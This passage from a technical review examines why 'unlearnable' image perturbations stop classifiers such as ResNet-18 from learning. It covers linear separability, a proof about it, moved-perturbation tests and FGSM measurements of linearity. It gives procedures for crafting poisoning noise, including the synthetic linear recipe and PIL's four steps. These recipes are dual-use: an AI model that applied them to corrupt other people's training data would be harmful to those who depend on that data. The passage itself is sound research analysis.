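Shah and colleagues also looked for simplicity bias in larger networks. They stacked a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph, pairing every 0 with a car and every 1 with a truck. To find out which half a trained network used, they shuffled one half among the images, which broke its connection with the label. Shuffling the photographs had no effect on the outputs of any of the four standard architectures they tested, including ResNet-50. Shuffling the digits made the outputs useless for telling the classes apart. The photographs were also informative, since a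 network trained on them alone reached 95.4%. The test only examined outputs, so the hidden layers could still have contained features of cars and trucks.

In another experiment, the simple feature predicted only 95% of labels correctly, while each of several complex features predicted all of them. The networks still relied entirely on the simple feature and reached about 95% test accuracy. The same networks reached 100% when trained without the simple feature. Unlearnable data seem to behave differently, because mixing in a modest share of clean images restores much of the accuracy.

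### How an invisible perturbation can be a strong feature

Unlike the digits and brightness changes in these experiments, a perturbation within the standard budget is not easy to see, but it can still be a strong feature because a network adds up small changes across thousands of pixel values.

If a perturbation changes each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, its Euclidean length is

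$$\sqrt{3072}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 1.74.$$

A change of the same size to a single value has a length of only 0.03.

A CIFAR-10 image is much longer than 1.74, but its length is spread over many directions. If the perturbation is a random pattern of plus and minus signs, the image's component along that pattern is typically as large as its root-mean-square pixel value, which is at most 1 and about 0.5 for a picture of medium brightness. The perturbation therefore moves such an image by 1.74 in a direction where its original component is typically about 0.5.

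The perturbation is also more consistent than the images it is added to. Class-wise noise is the same for every image in a class, so its contributions to the gradient add up over a batch. Images of cars differ in colour, position and background, so much of what their natural features contribute cancels out.

The perturbation's advantage grows with image size. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same budget allows a perturbation of length about 12.2, which is no easier to see than the shorter one allowed in a smaller image. The typical component of natural content along a random pattern does not grow with image size.

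With sample-wise noise, the perturbations of a class need not point in the same direction. But Zhu and colleagues found that sample-wise and class-wise perturbations had similar directions and distributions, and that training curves were similar for the two forms of error-minimising noise.

### A proof that some poisoned datasets are linearly separable

Zhu and colleagues turned this reasoning about length into a theorem. It applies to any dataset of $N$ images in $C$ classes, with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1 per image. For each class $k$, the data owner draws one perturbation $v_k$, setting each of its $d$ entries to $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ by a fair coin toss, and adds it to every image of that class. With probability at least

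$$1-NC\left(2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/18}+e^{-d/32}\right),$$

a linear classifier can then sort all the perturbed images into their classes. Unlike Yu and colleagues' finding about perturbations on their own, the theorem concerns the images with the perturbations added, which are the data that a trainer actually receives.

The proof uses the perturbations themselves as the classifier's weights. For an image $x$ of class $y$, the score for class $k$ is

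$$\langle v_k,\,x+v_y\rangle=\langle v_k,x\rangle+\langle v_k,v_y\rangle.$$

For the correct class, the last term is $\langle v_y,v_y\rangle=d\varepsilon^2$. For any other class, it is $\varepsilon^2$ times a sum of $d$ random signs, which mostly cancel. The term $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ is also a sum with random signs, so it is usually small compared with $d\varepsilon^2$ when $d$ is large.

McDiarmid's inequality limits the probability that a sum of this kind is far from its average. Zhu and colleagues use it to bound the probability that any $\langle v_k,x\rangle$ exceeds $d\varepsilon^2/3$ in absolute value, or that the product of two different perturbations exceeds $d\varepsilon^2/4$. If neither happens, the correct class scores more than $\tfrac{2}{3}d\varepsilon^2$ and every other class scores less than $\tfrac{7}{12}d\varepsilon^2$, so the classifier is correct. Adding the probabilities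 of failure over all images and classes gives the factor $NC$.

By the same reasoning, a perturbation of order $\sqrt{\log(NC)/d}$ per pixel value is enough, so larger images need smaller changes to each value.

However, the theorem guarantees nothing for CIFAR-10 at the standard budget, because $d\varepsilon^2/18$ is only about 0.17 while $NC$ is 500,000, which makes the lower bound on the probability a large negative number. With the same numbers of images and classes, the bound becomes positive only when $d$ exceeds about 253,000, or colour images of roughly 291 by 291 pixels, so 224 by 224 images are still too small.

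The proof's classifier is far more accurate than the bound implies. When Zhu and colleagues drew such perturbations at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, the classifier correctly classified 49,963 of the 50,000 training images. The bound is loose because it has to hold for any set of images and adds up the worst cases.

A second theorem covers patterns that divide the image into $k$ regions and change all the values in a region by the same amount. Its bound is the same but with $k$ in place of $d$, so it falls even further short of a guarantee for the 16-region pattern that Zhu and colleagues tested. In their experiments, this pattern still made CIFAR-10 almost linearly separable.

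### From separable data to a network that fails

The theorem shows that a linear classifier for the perturbed images exists. It does not prove that a deep network trained by gradient descent will find that classifier, or that the network will then stop learning semantic features. It also gives no estimate of clean test accuracy.

Linear separability is not harmful in itself. A linear classifier can almost always sort 1,000 CIFAR-10 images perfectly, whatever their labels, because each image has more pixel values than there are images in the set. A network can still learn useful features from such a small set. The perturbations are different because one simple rule fits all 50,000 images and also works on new perturbed ones.

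To connect the theorem with deep networks, Zhu and colleagues rely on an earlier finding by Kalimeris and colleagues that networks first learn functions closely correlated with the linear features of the data. In their own small experiment, a network trained on linearly separable data behaved much like a linear model. These results make it plausible that a network learns the perturbation early, but they do not prove what the network does afterwards.

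Their results also show that noise can impair training without being linearly separable. A linear model could fit only 78.49% of images with robust error-minimising noise, yet a network trained on these images had a clean test accuracy of 25.30%. Two-layer networks fitted 99.41% of the same images. A shortcut can therefore be easy for a small nonlinear network to learn even if a linear model cannot fully use it.

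### Newer theory for nonlinear networks

More recent work studies nonlinear networks directly, mostly small ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) sought a general definition of features in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, because earlier demonstrations of simplicity bias used partly artificial datasets such as the stacked digits and photographs. They report rigorously establishing simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

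The XOR problem is a closer model of the competition between a perturbation and a picture. The label depends on two inputs together, and neither predicts it alone, so a linear model cannot learn the rule. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) added a third input that serves as a shortcut. They split each hidden unit's weights into a part that supports the XOR rule, a part that opposes it, a part that follows the shortcut and a remainder. They prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step on a small random batch, prioritises the shortcut. *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory* (2026) cites this proof and related work by Qiu and colleagues as having established that simple shortcuts compete with rules that depend on several inputs at once.

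Two other papers are about the order in which networks learn features. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) models a two-layer network as learning one feature at a time, with a plateau in the loss before each. The paper proves that this description matches gradient descent for diagonal linear networks, a much simplified kind, when the starting weights are close to zero. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes between easy and hard directions in the data. A network begins to learn the easy directions within a few gradient steps, while its weights stay roughly orthogonal to the hard ones over any fixed number of steps. The paper uses a heuristic argument to describe longer training.

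An easy feature could delay a hard one without starving it, because the network could still learn the hard feature later as long as some loss remained. With unlearnable data, the perturbation removes nearly all of the loss, so the order of learning may decide whether the network learns the hard feature at all, though these two papers do not prove this.

In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) examine whether a shortcut keeps its early lead. They study fully connected ReLU networks of any depth, trained with a squared-error loss, and treat the training images as players in a game. Each image pushes the network towards either a shortcut or a "core" feature, which always gives the correct class, and pushes that reduce the loss more become more common. Unlike Pezeshki and colleagues, they let the network's features change during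 training. However, they assume that separate subnetworks for the shortcut and the core feature have already formed, so their analysis does not cover how a network first acquires a semantic feature.

Li and colleagues conclude that networks first learn the features that explain more of the variance, which gives shortcuts an early advantage. They find that, in the long run, gradient descent on the full dataset favours the shortcut, while SGD on small batches favours the core feature. In their experiment with coloured digits, the network learned colour quickly and relied on the digits only later.

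The result for small batches is hard to reconcile with results on unlearnable data. Networks trained on unlearnable CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 still fall to about chance accuracy on clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also found that clean accuracy rose early and collapsed later, the reverse of the order with coloured digits. This may be because the colours sometimes contradicted the labels, which left errors that only a semantic feature could correct. The perturbations in a fully poisoned dataset never contradict the labels, so they would leave no such errors.

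## Experiments on whether the perturbation is a linear shortcut

Gradient starvation can explain unlearnable data only if the perturbations are features that a network learns easily. Yu and colleagues made this idea measurable by claiming that the methods work because the perturbations are almost linearly separable. If they are right, noise should ruin a network if and only if it is separable, and a network trained on the data should base its predictions on the perturbation. Later experiments support these predictions for some kinds of noise and contradict them for others.

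### Fitting linear models to the perturbations

Yu and colleagues first plotted the perturbations with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. Perturbations for images of the same class formed tight clusters, while clean images of different classes were mixed together. Such plots are only suggestive because, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out, data can look mixed in a t-SNE plot and still be linearly separable.

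Yu and colleagues then measured separability directly. They generated CIFAR-10 perturbations with the official code for each method, gave each perturbation the label of its image, flattened it into a vector of 3,072 numbers and scaled the vector to unit length. They then fitted a linear classifier and a two-layer network with 30 hidden units to these vectors. The table gives their training accuracy in per cent.

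| Data | Linear model | Two-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 49.9 | 70.1 |
| DeepConfuse perturbations | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Neural tangent perturbations | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Error-minimising noise | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted | 91.5 | 99.9 |
| Adversarial poisoning, targeted | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The linear classifier's perfect fit to the training data must come from a real pattern in the perturbations, because it has too few parameters to fit that many images by chance. With two classes and random labels, a linear classifier can typically fit only about twice as many points as there are dimensions, or roughly 6,100 here. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and the same classifier got only half of the clean ones right.

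The surrogate model's ReLU units are not the reason a linear model can fit the perturbations. Surrogates normally use these units, which make a network's output a piecewise linear function of its input, so perturbations computed on such a network might inherit some of that linearity. Yu and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with tanh units, whose response is a smooth curve, and computed new perturbations. A linear model still fitted 100% of the error-minimising noise and 92.7% of the untargeted adversarial noise.

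Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the fits on eleven unlearnable datasets, several of them newer. A linear model reached 99.93% or 100% accuracy on ten of the eleven. They suggest that an optimiser can easily find a solution that uses separable noise, but do not explain why.

### Separable noise without optimisation

All of these perturbations have other properties besides separability, and any of those could be doing the damage. Yu and colleagues therefore built noise that was separable by design and had no connection with images, surrogates or losses. They adapted a method by Isabelle Guyon for generating artificial classification data. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, it works as follows:

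1. Give each class its own corner of a 25-dimensional hypercube.
2. For each image of the class, draw 25 normally distributed numbers, mix them with a random matrix that belongs to the class, and add the result to the coordinates of the corner.
3. Repeat each of the 25 numbers over a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, lay the patches out in a five-by-five grid, and crop the grid to 32 by 32 pixels.
4. Scale the pattern down and add it to the image.

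The second step produces a cloud of points around each corner. If the corners are far enough apart relative to the spread of the clouds, a flat boundary can separate any two classes. After the third step, each perturbation is a faint mosaic of squares, similar but not identical for images of the same class.

The total length of this noise may not exceed $\sqrt{3072}\times 6/255\approx 1.30$. That is less than the 1.74 possible under the standard budget of 8/255 per colour value, but a single value may change by more than 8/255.

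Generating the noise took less than three seconds without a graphics processor. On CIFAR-10 with a graphics processor, error-minimising noise took about 3,500 seconds and adversarial poisoning took about 4,100.

A ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise reached 13.54% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 94.69% after training on clean images. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 8.0%. Three other architectures trained on the perturbed CIFAR-10 scored between 10.6% and 28.3%. Clean accuracy stayed low throughout training, whereas under class-wise random noise it rose early.

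The earlier explanations cannot account for this result. The noise is generated without a surrogate model, so it cannot work by lowering a surrogate's loss. It is also generated without using any images, so it cannot work by adding brittle features of another class.

Yu and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they say that synthetic linear noise is as powerful as the optimised methods. With this noise, ResNet-18 reached 9.0% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 11.0% on the 100-class subset of ImageNet, while guessing would give 1% on either. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracies on CIFAR-100 of 2.09% for error-minimising noise and 3.73% for adversarial poisoning.

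Later papers also found the noise somewhat weaker on CIFAR-10. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured 25.75% with the same limit on length, and Liu and colleagues measured 23.92% with a limit of 1. Each figure is within about a percentage point of the same paper's result for error-minimising noise.

### Whether separability is enough

Yu and colleagues concluded from this experiment that linear separability is sufficient for noise to ruin training. Taken literally, this cannot be true, because the noise must also be strong enough, and separability does not depend on its size. They scaled every perturbation to length one before fitting the linear model, so perturbations a thousand times weaker would have given the same 100%, but noise that weak would hardly affect a network trained on photographs.

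Another experiment in the same paper shows that separable noise can fail to impair training even at full strength. Yu and colleagues generated a separate number for every pixel value instead of using patches, and kept everything else the same. They trained ResNet-18 with the usual random crops and flips, and its clean test accuracy stayed high on house numbers, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They suggest that patches make the noise more effective because neighbouring pixels become similar, as in natural images.

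Random cropping is one reason this might matter. The usual crop pads an image by four pixels on each side and cuts out a 32 by 32 window, so a pattern can end up in 81 positions, and mirroring doubles the number of possible versions to 162. A fine-grained random pattern barely resembles itself after a shift of one pixel, so the network receives up to 162 almost unrelated versions of it.

A linear classifier does best by using the average of all the versions as its template. Each version's component along that template is only about $1/\sqrt{162}$, or a thirteenth, as large as the original pattern's component along itself. This reduces an effective length of 1.30 to about 0.10, well below the roughly 0.5 that the content of a moderately bright image typically contributes along a random direction. By contrast, when the pattern is made of patches eight pixels wide, a sideways shift of one pixel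 changes only an eighth of the values.

However, cropping is probably not the whole explanation. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on class-wise noise drawn independently for every pixel, without patches, and its accuracy was 10.03%. They almost certainly used crops and flips, because their network reached 94.37% when trained on clean data, whereas Liu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached only 83.93% without crops and flips. A deep network isn't restricted to one template per class, and can learn filters that recognise a texture wherever it appears in the image.

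The difference may lie in how much the noise varies within a class, since class-wise noise does not vary at all. In Yu and colleagues' recipe, the random scatter around each corner grows with the number of coordinates, because mixing turns each number into a sum of as many random terms as there are coordinates. Going from 25 coordinates to 1,024, the number of pixels in one colour channel, makes the scatter about 6.4 times larger relative to the corner. The classes can remain separable, but once the noise is scaled to the same total length, the part that all images of a class share is much weaker. Leaving out the patches therefore also weakened the shared part, and the experiment cannot show which change mattered.

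In either case, besides being separable, the noise must contain a strong component that recurs across the images of a class and that the network can still recognise after augmentation. Synthetic noise with patches meets these requirements quite well. ResNet-18 scored 10.6% under Cutout, which blanks out a square of each image, and 17.7% under CutMix, which pastes in part of another image. Mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels, raised accuracy to 39.5%. Accuracy with error-minimising noise was higher under all three, at 18.9%, 32.3% and 57.4% respectively.

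### Autoregressive noise and the question of necessity

Perturbations don't have to be linearly separable to impair training. In the eleventh dataset that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested, which used autoregressive noise, a linear model could fit only 39.58% of the perturbations, compared with 53.88% of the clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on this dataset reached only 13.77% accuracy on clean test images. Liu and colleagues measured 17.57% for the same kind of noise, and Zhu and colleagues measured 17.41%.

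A made-up example in one dimension shows how noise can be easy for a network and hard for a linear model. Suppose that in the noise for ships, each value equals the previous value minus the one before that. Starting from 2 and 3, this gives

$$2,\; 3,\; 1,\; -2,\; -3,\; -1,\; 2,\; 3,\; \dots$$

In the noise for trucks, each value is minus the sum of the previous two. The same starting values give

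$$2,\; 3,\; -5,\; 2,\; 3,\; -5,\; 2,\; 3,\; \dots$$

The filter $(1,-1,1)$ slides along each sequence, adding the two outer values of each group of three and subtracting the middle one. On the ship noise it gives $2-3+1=0$, then $3-1-2=0$. The result is zero at every position, whatever the starting values, because the filter is the ship rule with all its terms moved to one side. On the truck noise it gives −6, 10 and −4 in a repeating cycle.

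A linear model cannot use this difference. If the ship noise starts from −2 and −3 instead, the rule produces the same sequence with the signs reversed. A fixed set of weights that raises the score for "ship" on the first sequence must lower it by the same amount on the second. When the starting values are random and as often negative as positive, the ship noise averages to zero, so there is no template to find. Adding up the filter's outputs does not help either, since −6, 10 and −4 sum to zero.

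A single nonlinear step solves the problem: taking the absolute value of the filter's output, which two ReLU units can compute. The absolute values sum to 20 over the three positions for trucks and to zero for ships. A convolutional layer applies the same filter at every position, so it can detect this difference across the whole image. The rule still holds after cropping because it applies everywhere in the pattern.

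Real autoregressive noise is two-dimensional, and its total length is at most 1. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues note that a simple two-layer convolutional network can separate it by class, and they suggest that "simple" may describe effective perturbations better than "linearly separable".

So whether a rule is simple depends on the network. In the example, the filter's output averages zero in both classes, like the 3-slab feature that Shah and colleagues' networks failed to learn when an easier feature was available. But a convolutional network can learn such a rule easily, because the rule repeats over hundreds of positions and the network's layers are built to detect repeated local patterns.

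The effect also occurs outside convolutional networks. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which cuts an image into small squares and processes them as a sequence. Its accuracy was 84.99% after training on clean data and 17.13% after training on autoregressive data. Local filters could still explain this result, because a vision transformer's first layer applies the same linear filters to every square.

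### One-pixel shortcuts and class-wise blurring

Two other methods use neither a surrogate model nor the standard perturbation budget. A one-pixel shortcut changes the same pixel in every image of a class, by any amount. A linear model fits 99.93% of these perturbations, and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured a clean test accuracy of 15.35% for a ResNet-18 trained on the perturbed images. These results are consistent with a linear shortcut, and they are further evidence that noise need not resemble natural images locally, since a lone altered pixel has nothing in common with its neighbours.

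*CUDA* blurs the images instead of adding a pattern. It draws a random filter for each class and applies it to every image in that class, so that the network can learn to recognise the filter. The change depends on the content of each image, so there is no fixed pattern for a linear model to detect.

In its original form, CUDA changes a CIFAR-10 pixel value by about 21.87/255 on average, well above the standard limit of 8/255. Liu and colleagues found that it reduced ResNet-18's accuracy to 24.74%. When they limited the changes to 8/255, accuracy was 87.45%, compared with 91.45% on clean data. Without crops and flips, the limited version had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 83.93% to 65.47%. A network can therefore use a class-wise blur as a shortcut, but most of CUDA's effect comes from exceeding the standard limit.

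### Perturbations alone and perturbed images

Zhu and colleagues object to the linear explanation because adversarial poisoning, like autoregressive noise, has poor linear separability, close to that of clean data. This seems to contradict the 91.5% and 100% that Yu and colleagues measured for adversarial poisoning. Most of the disagreement comes from whether the linear model is fitted to the perturbations alone or to the perturbed images.

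For adversarial poisoning, Zhu and colleagues found that a linear model fitted 86.53% of the perturbations but only 56.96% of the perturbed images, compared with 47.99% of clean images. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found a similar gap with the targeted form of the attack, with 100% on the perturbations and 62.40% on the perturbed images, compared with 53.94% on clean images. The description "close to that of clean data" therefore fits the perturbed images but not the perturbations. For autoregressive noise it fits both, at 42.09% and 48.13%.

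The remaining gap between 86.53% and 100% could have several causes. Untargeted perturbations are harder to fit than targeted ones, and 86.53% is closer to Yu and colleagues' result for the untargeted form. The fitting procedures also differed. Yu and colleagues ran their optimiser for 50 steps and reached 49.9% on clean images, while Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran theirs for 500 and reached about 54%. Stopping a fit early makes data look less separable than they are.

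One disagreement is too large to be explained this way. On images with neural tangent perturbations, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' linear model reached 31.48% accuracy, much lower than on clean images, while Zhu and colleagues' reached 95.02%. Both groups could fit the perturbations alone almost perfectly. Neither paper explains the difference, so it remains uncertain whether these images are linearly separable.

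The perturbed images matter more than the perturbations alone for explaining what happens in training, because the network sees only the perturbed images. With error-minimising noise or synthetic linear noise, a linear model can classify these images, so the data contain a linear shortcut in the full sense. Adversarial poisoning does not create such a shortcut. A linear model scores only about nine points higher on the poisoned images than on clean ones, yet Fowl and colleagues' deep network fitted 99.99% of the poisoned training set. The network must have used something that a linear model cannot extract from the images, even though the perturbations look simple on their own.

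Linear separability also poorly predicts how much damage a method does. Across nine methods, Zhu and colleagues found that the rank correlation between the loss of clean accuracy and the linear fit was 0.03 for the perturbations and 0.28 for the perturbed images. Nine methods are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, and most of the perturbation sets have fits above 90%, which leaves little variation to compare. The two clearest exceptions are still informative, because adversarial poisoning and autoregressive noise reduce accuracy to 11.21% and 17.41% even though a linear model has difficulty classifying the images they perturb.

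### Moving perturbations onto other images

A good linear fit shows that a network could use a pattern, but doesn't show that it relies on it. Liu and colleagues tested reliance by moving perturbations between images. They trained a ResNet-18 on an unlearnable dataset as usual, then added the perturbation $\delta_j$ from a randomly chosen training image to a clean image $x_i$. They counted how often the network predicted $y_j$, the label of the image the perturbation came from. A network that classified every clean image correctly and ignored the perturbations would score about 10%, because the two images share a class about a tenth of the time.

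The result depends greatly on the type of noise. The table compares it with the linear fits by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. All values are percentages.

| Noise | Linear fit to perturbations (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Linear fit to perturbed images (Sandoval-Segura and colleagues) | Network follows moved perturbation (Liu and colleagues) | Clean test accuracy (Liu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
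| Autoregressive | 39.58 | 53.97 | 99.52 | 17.57 |
| Synthetic linear | 100 | 100 | 94.10 | 23.92 |
| Neural tangent | 100 | 31.48 | 88.96 | 30.22 |
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 100 | 100 | 44.41 | 24.82 |
| Robust error-minimising | 100 | 77.21 | 17.71 | 23.24 |
| Adversarial, targeted | 100 | 62.40 | 17.19 | 19.11 |

Liu and colleagues also tested their own method, perturbation-induced linearisation (PIL), which computes perturbations against a linear classifier. The network's prediction followed the moved perturbation 96.60% of the time. When they added the perturbations to test images, the figure was 96.36%, so the network had not merely memorised the training images.

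For autoregressive noise, synthetic linear noise, neural tangent perturbations and PIL, this is strong evidence of a shortcut. The network's prediction depends almost entirely on the perturbation, and without it the network fails even on its own training images. A network trained on images with autoregressive noise correctly classified only 11.13% of the clean originals.

Linear separability does not predict which perturbations a network will follow. Networks follow autoregressive noise most closely, although a linear model can barely separate it by class. A linear model perfectly separates the perturbations from robust error-minimising noise and targeted adversarial poisoning, but networks mostly ignore them when they are moved to other images. In these two cases, the network either has not learned the linear model's simple rule or does not apply it when the image changes.

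A network trained on robust error-minimising noise does not rely on the pictures alone either, since it classified only 20.02% of the clean originals correctly. It seems to need each perturbation together with the image the data owner computed it for. An optimiser that adjusts a perturbation to one image can strengthen or weaken features already in that image, and such changes may mean little on another one.

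For targeted adversarial poisoning, Fowl and colleagues' account of brittle features suggests a more specific reason. On that account, the poisoned network associates brittle frog features with the label "cat" and brittle truck features with the label "frog". A perturbation made for a cat adds frog features and suppresses the cat's own features. On a clean picture of a truck, the same perturbation still adds frog features, but the truck's own features remain, so the network has evidence for both "cat" and "frog".

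If this is correct, many of the wrong answers in the moved-perturbation test should match the class that the network normally gives the clean picture. Liu and colleagues report only accuracies, so their results cannot confirm it. Self-ensemble protection computes its perturbations against several saved stages of a surrogate's training on clean data. In their test of this method, the network followed the moved perturbations only 27.12% of the time, which is at least compatible with the idea.

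Sample-wise error-minimising noise falls in between, at 44.41%. The network has learned some of the pattern in a way that carries over to other pictures, but more than half of the time a different picture overrides it. A low score could also mean that the network responds to the perturbation but responds more strongly to the new picture. Testing the network on the perturbations alone, as Feng and colleagues did for DeepConfuse, would help to distinguish a pattern that the network never learned from one whose effect is outweighed by the new picture.

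## Measuring whether poisoned networks become more linear

The moved-perturbation tests show which networks base their predictions on the perturbation, but not what kind of function those networks compute. Liu and colleagues propose that this function is close to linear. Fitting a linear classifier to the data cannot confirm this, because it tests only whether the data are linearly separable, and a deep network could classify linearly separable images by a highly nonlinear rule.

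### Perturbations from a linear surrogate

PIL, the method that Liu and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, replaces the deep surrogate with a linear classifier. For CIFAR-10 this classifier has 30,720 weights, one for each combination of colour value and class. It has no constant terms, so each class score is simply a weighted sum of the colour values. The method has four steps:

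1. Train the linear classifier on the clean images for 30 iterations.
2. Give each image a random starting perturbation within the standard budget of 8/255.
3. Hold the classifier fixed and improve each perturbation in 30 steps of projected gradient descent.
4. Subtract the perturbation from the image and release the result with its original label.

The third step lowers a weighted sum of two losses. With $h$ for the linear classifier and $u$ for a uniform distribution over the classes, the sum is

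$$\lambda\,\mathrm{CE}\big(h(\delta),\,y\big)+(1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(x-\delta)\,\|\,u\big).$$

The cross-entropy term (CE) is small when the linear classifier assigns the perturbation, on its own, to the image's class, so it encodes the label in the perturbation. The other term is a Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is small when the classifier gives all classes the same probability on the released image, so it hides the image's class from the classifier. Liu and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.9.

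The subtraction makes the two aims compatible. Because the classifier is linear and has no constant terms, its scores obey

$$h(x-\delta)=h(x)-h(\delta).$$

A perturbation that scores highly for "cat" therefore lowers the released image's score for "cat". Up to a point, this cancels the image's own evidence for "cat", as the KL term requires. Adding the perturbation would strengthen that evidence instead. The cross-entropy term continues to lower the score after the evidence has cancelled, so the surrogate probably scores the released cat image lower for "cat" than for any other class. With $\lambda=1$, the method closely resembles an untargeted adversarial attack on the linear classifier.

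Generating the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 40.53 seconds, compared with about 1,650 seconds for error-minimising noise and about 40,000 for adversarial poisoning. A ResNet-18 reached 12.77% clean test accuracy when trained on the perturbed data and 92.11% when trained on clean data. Four other architectures trained on the perturbed data reached between 14.05% and 20.32%.

Liu and colleagues also varied $\lambda$, which helps separate the effects of the two losses. A ResNet-18 trained with crops and flips still reached 90.71% accuracy with only the KL term, but only 13.12% with only the cross-entropy term and 15.98% with $\lambda=0.9$. The 15.98% comes from the same setting as the 12.77% above, so repeated runs can differ by about three points, and the KL term makes no clear difference here. It does lower accuracy under some other augmentations. With Cutout, for example, accuracy was 12.34%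 at $\lambda=0.9$ and 21.58% without the KL term.

Hiding the evidence that a linear model would use thus barely hinders a deep network, which can learn from the rest of the picture. The harm comes from the encoded label, and the encoding need not relate to natural images. Liu and colleagues found that PIL still works when the surrogate is left untrained, with random weights. Its perturbations are then arbitrary linear patterns, much like synthetic linear noise. They are somewhat weaker under random rotations, where accuracy was 27.99% instead of 18.15%.

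The subtraction also makes it possible to test whether a network learns only the surrogate's rule with its sign reversed, so that it predicts "cat" when the surrogate gives "cat" its lowest score. The surrogate does better than chance on clean images, so such a network should do worse than chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. All five architectures scored above 10%. Accuracy fell below chance, to between 7% and 8%, only in two runs that omitted crops and flips and put less weight on the label term. The reversed rule is therefore at most part of what these networks learn.

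### The linearisation hypothesis

PIL is designed to make the trainer's network learn a linear mapping from the perturbation to the label. Liu and colleagues suspect that other unlearnable data have the same effect without being designed for it. Under this hypothesis, the perturbations confine a deep network to functions that a linear model can compute, which are too simple to capture the content of photographs.

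Limited capacity cannot fully explain the failure, because a linear model can classify 40% to 50% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, far more than most poisoned networks do. Linear classifiers can also outperform deep ones when both train on poisoned data. Which function the network learns matters more, and the shortcut explanation already covers that. Linearisation could still contribute to the failure, but only measuring trained networks can show whether they become more linear.

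To measure it, Liu and colleagues use the accuracy that a network loses under FGSM, the one-step attack. FGSM replaces a test image $x$ with

$$x'=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(x),\,y\big),$$

so every colour value moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The reasoning comes from Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the attack in 2014. They argued that a single step is enough because networks are nearly linear around each image, so thousands of tiny changes add up. Liu and colleagues turn this round and treat a larger loss of accuracy as a sign of a more linear network.

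### Results on partly poisoned data

A fully poisoned network's clean accuracy is too low to fall much further, so the researchers trained ResNet-18s on mixtures in which between 10% and 90% of the CIFAR-10 images were perturbed. They compared each network with a control trained only on the mixture's clean images, repeated to match the mixture's total number of images.

With PIL perturbations on half the images, for example, FGSM with a step of 1/255 cut accuracy from 89.73% to 45.33%, a loss of 44.40 points. The control lost 28.00 points, so the extra loss was 16.40 points. The table gives this extra loss in percentage points for each method, calculated from Liu and colleagues' reported accuracies. A negative number means the control lost more.

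| Noise | 10% perturbed | 50% perturbed | 90% perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, targeted | 0.90 | 25.44 | 32.00 |
| Autoregressive | 5.65 | 25.15 | 39.27 |
| Neural tangent | −0.74 | 17.50 | 35.03 |
| Robust error-minimising | 1.56 | 17.48 | 30.33 |
| PIL | 1.41 | 16.40 | 34.99 |
| Synthetic linear | 6.02 | 14.26 | 28.84 |
| Error-minimising | 4.07 | 13.37 | 32.04 |
| Self-ensemble protection | −7.98 | 9.60 | 25.70 |

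The control runs show how much these figures vary by chance. At each share of perturbed images, the paper contains seven different control runs with the same description, since two methods share one. Controls trained on half the clean images lost between 23.1 and 29.2 points at 1/255, a spread of about six points. All eight extra losses at 50% are larger than this spread, and those at 90% are far larger, so chance doesn't explain why networks trained on many perturbed images are easier to fool with FGSM.

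There is little evidence of an effect when 10% of the images are perturbed. At 1/255, the PIL network lost 30.40 points of accuracy and its control lost 28.99, a smaller difference than that among the controls, whose losses ranged from 27.3 to 31.2. Both networks classified about 62% of the images correctly after the attack, and the PIL network lost slightly more only because it started from a higher accuracy. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe it as noticeably more vulnerable than its control.

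For self-ensemble protection, the difference at 10% is clearly in the opposite direction. Its perturbations resemble adversarial examples that keep their correct labels, so a small share of them may act like mild adversarial training and make the network more robust.

The order of the methods does not fit the hypothesis either. If FGSM losses measured linearity, they should be largest for noise that a linear model can easily use. But the largest extra losses at 50% come from autoregressive noise and targeted adversarial poisoning, which make the images little or no easier for a linear model to classify. Synthetic linear noise and sample-wise error-minimising noise, which make the images linearly separable, are near the bottom of the table. PIL, the only method designed to linearise the network, is in the middle.

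Partly poisoned networks also do not show the failure on clean images that the hypothesis is meant to explain. The PIL network was more accurate on clean images than its control both with half the training images perturbed (89.73% against 87.69%) and with 90% perturbed (74.81% against 68.78%), even though it was more linear by the FGSM measure. Fully poisoned networks may be more linear still, but the measure cannot show this.

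The extra loss also includes any difference in starting accuracy, which matters most for large steps because they leave little accuracy in either network. At 8/255, targeted adversarial poisoning still has an extra loss of 1.38 points in the 50% mixture, but only because the poisoned network started 1.67 points higher than its control. After the attack, the poisoned network was slightly more accurate, at 10.73% against 10.44%.

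### Two equally linear classifiers

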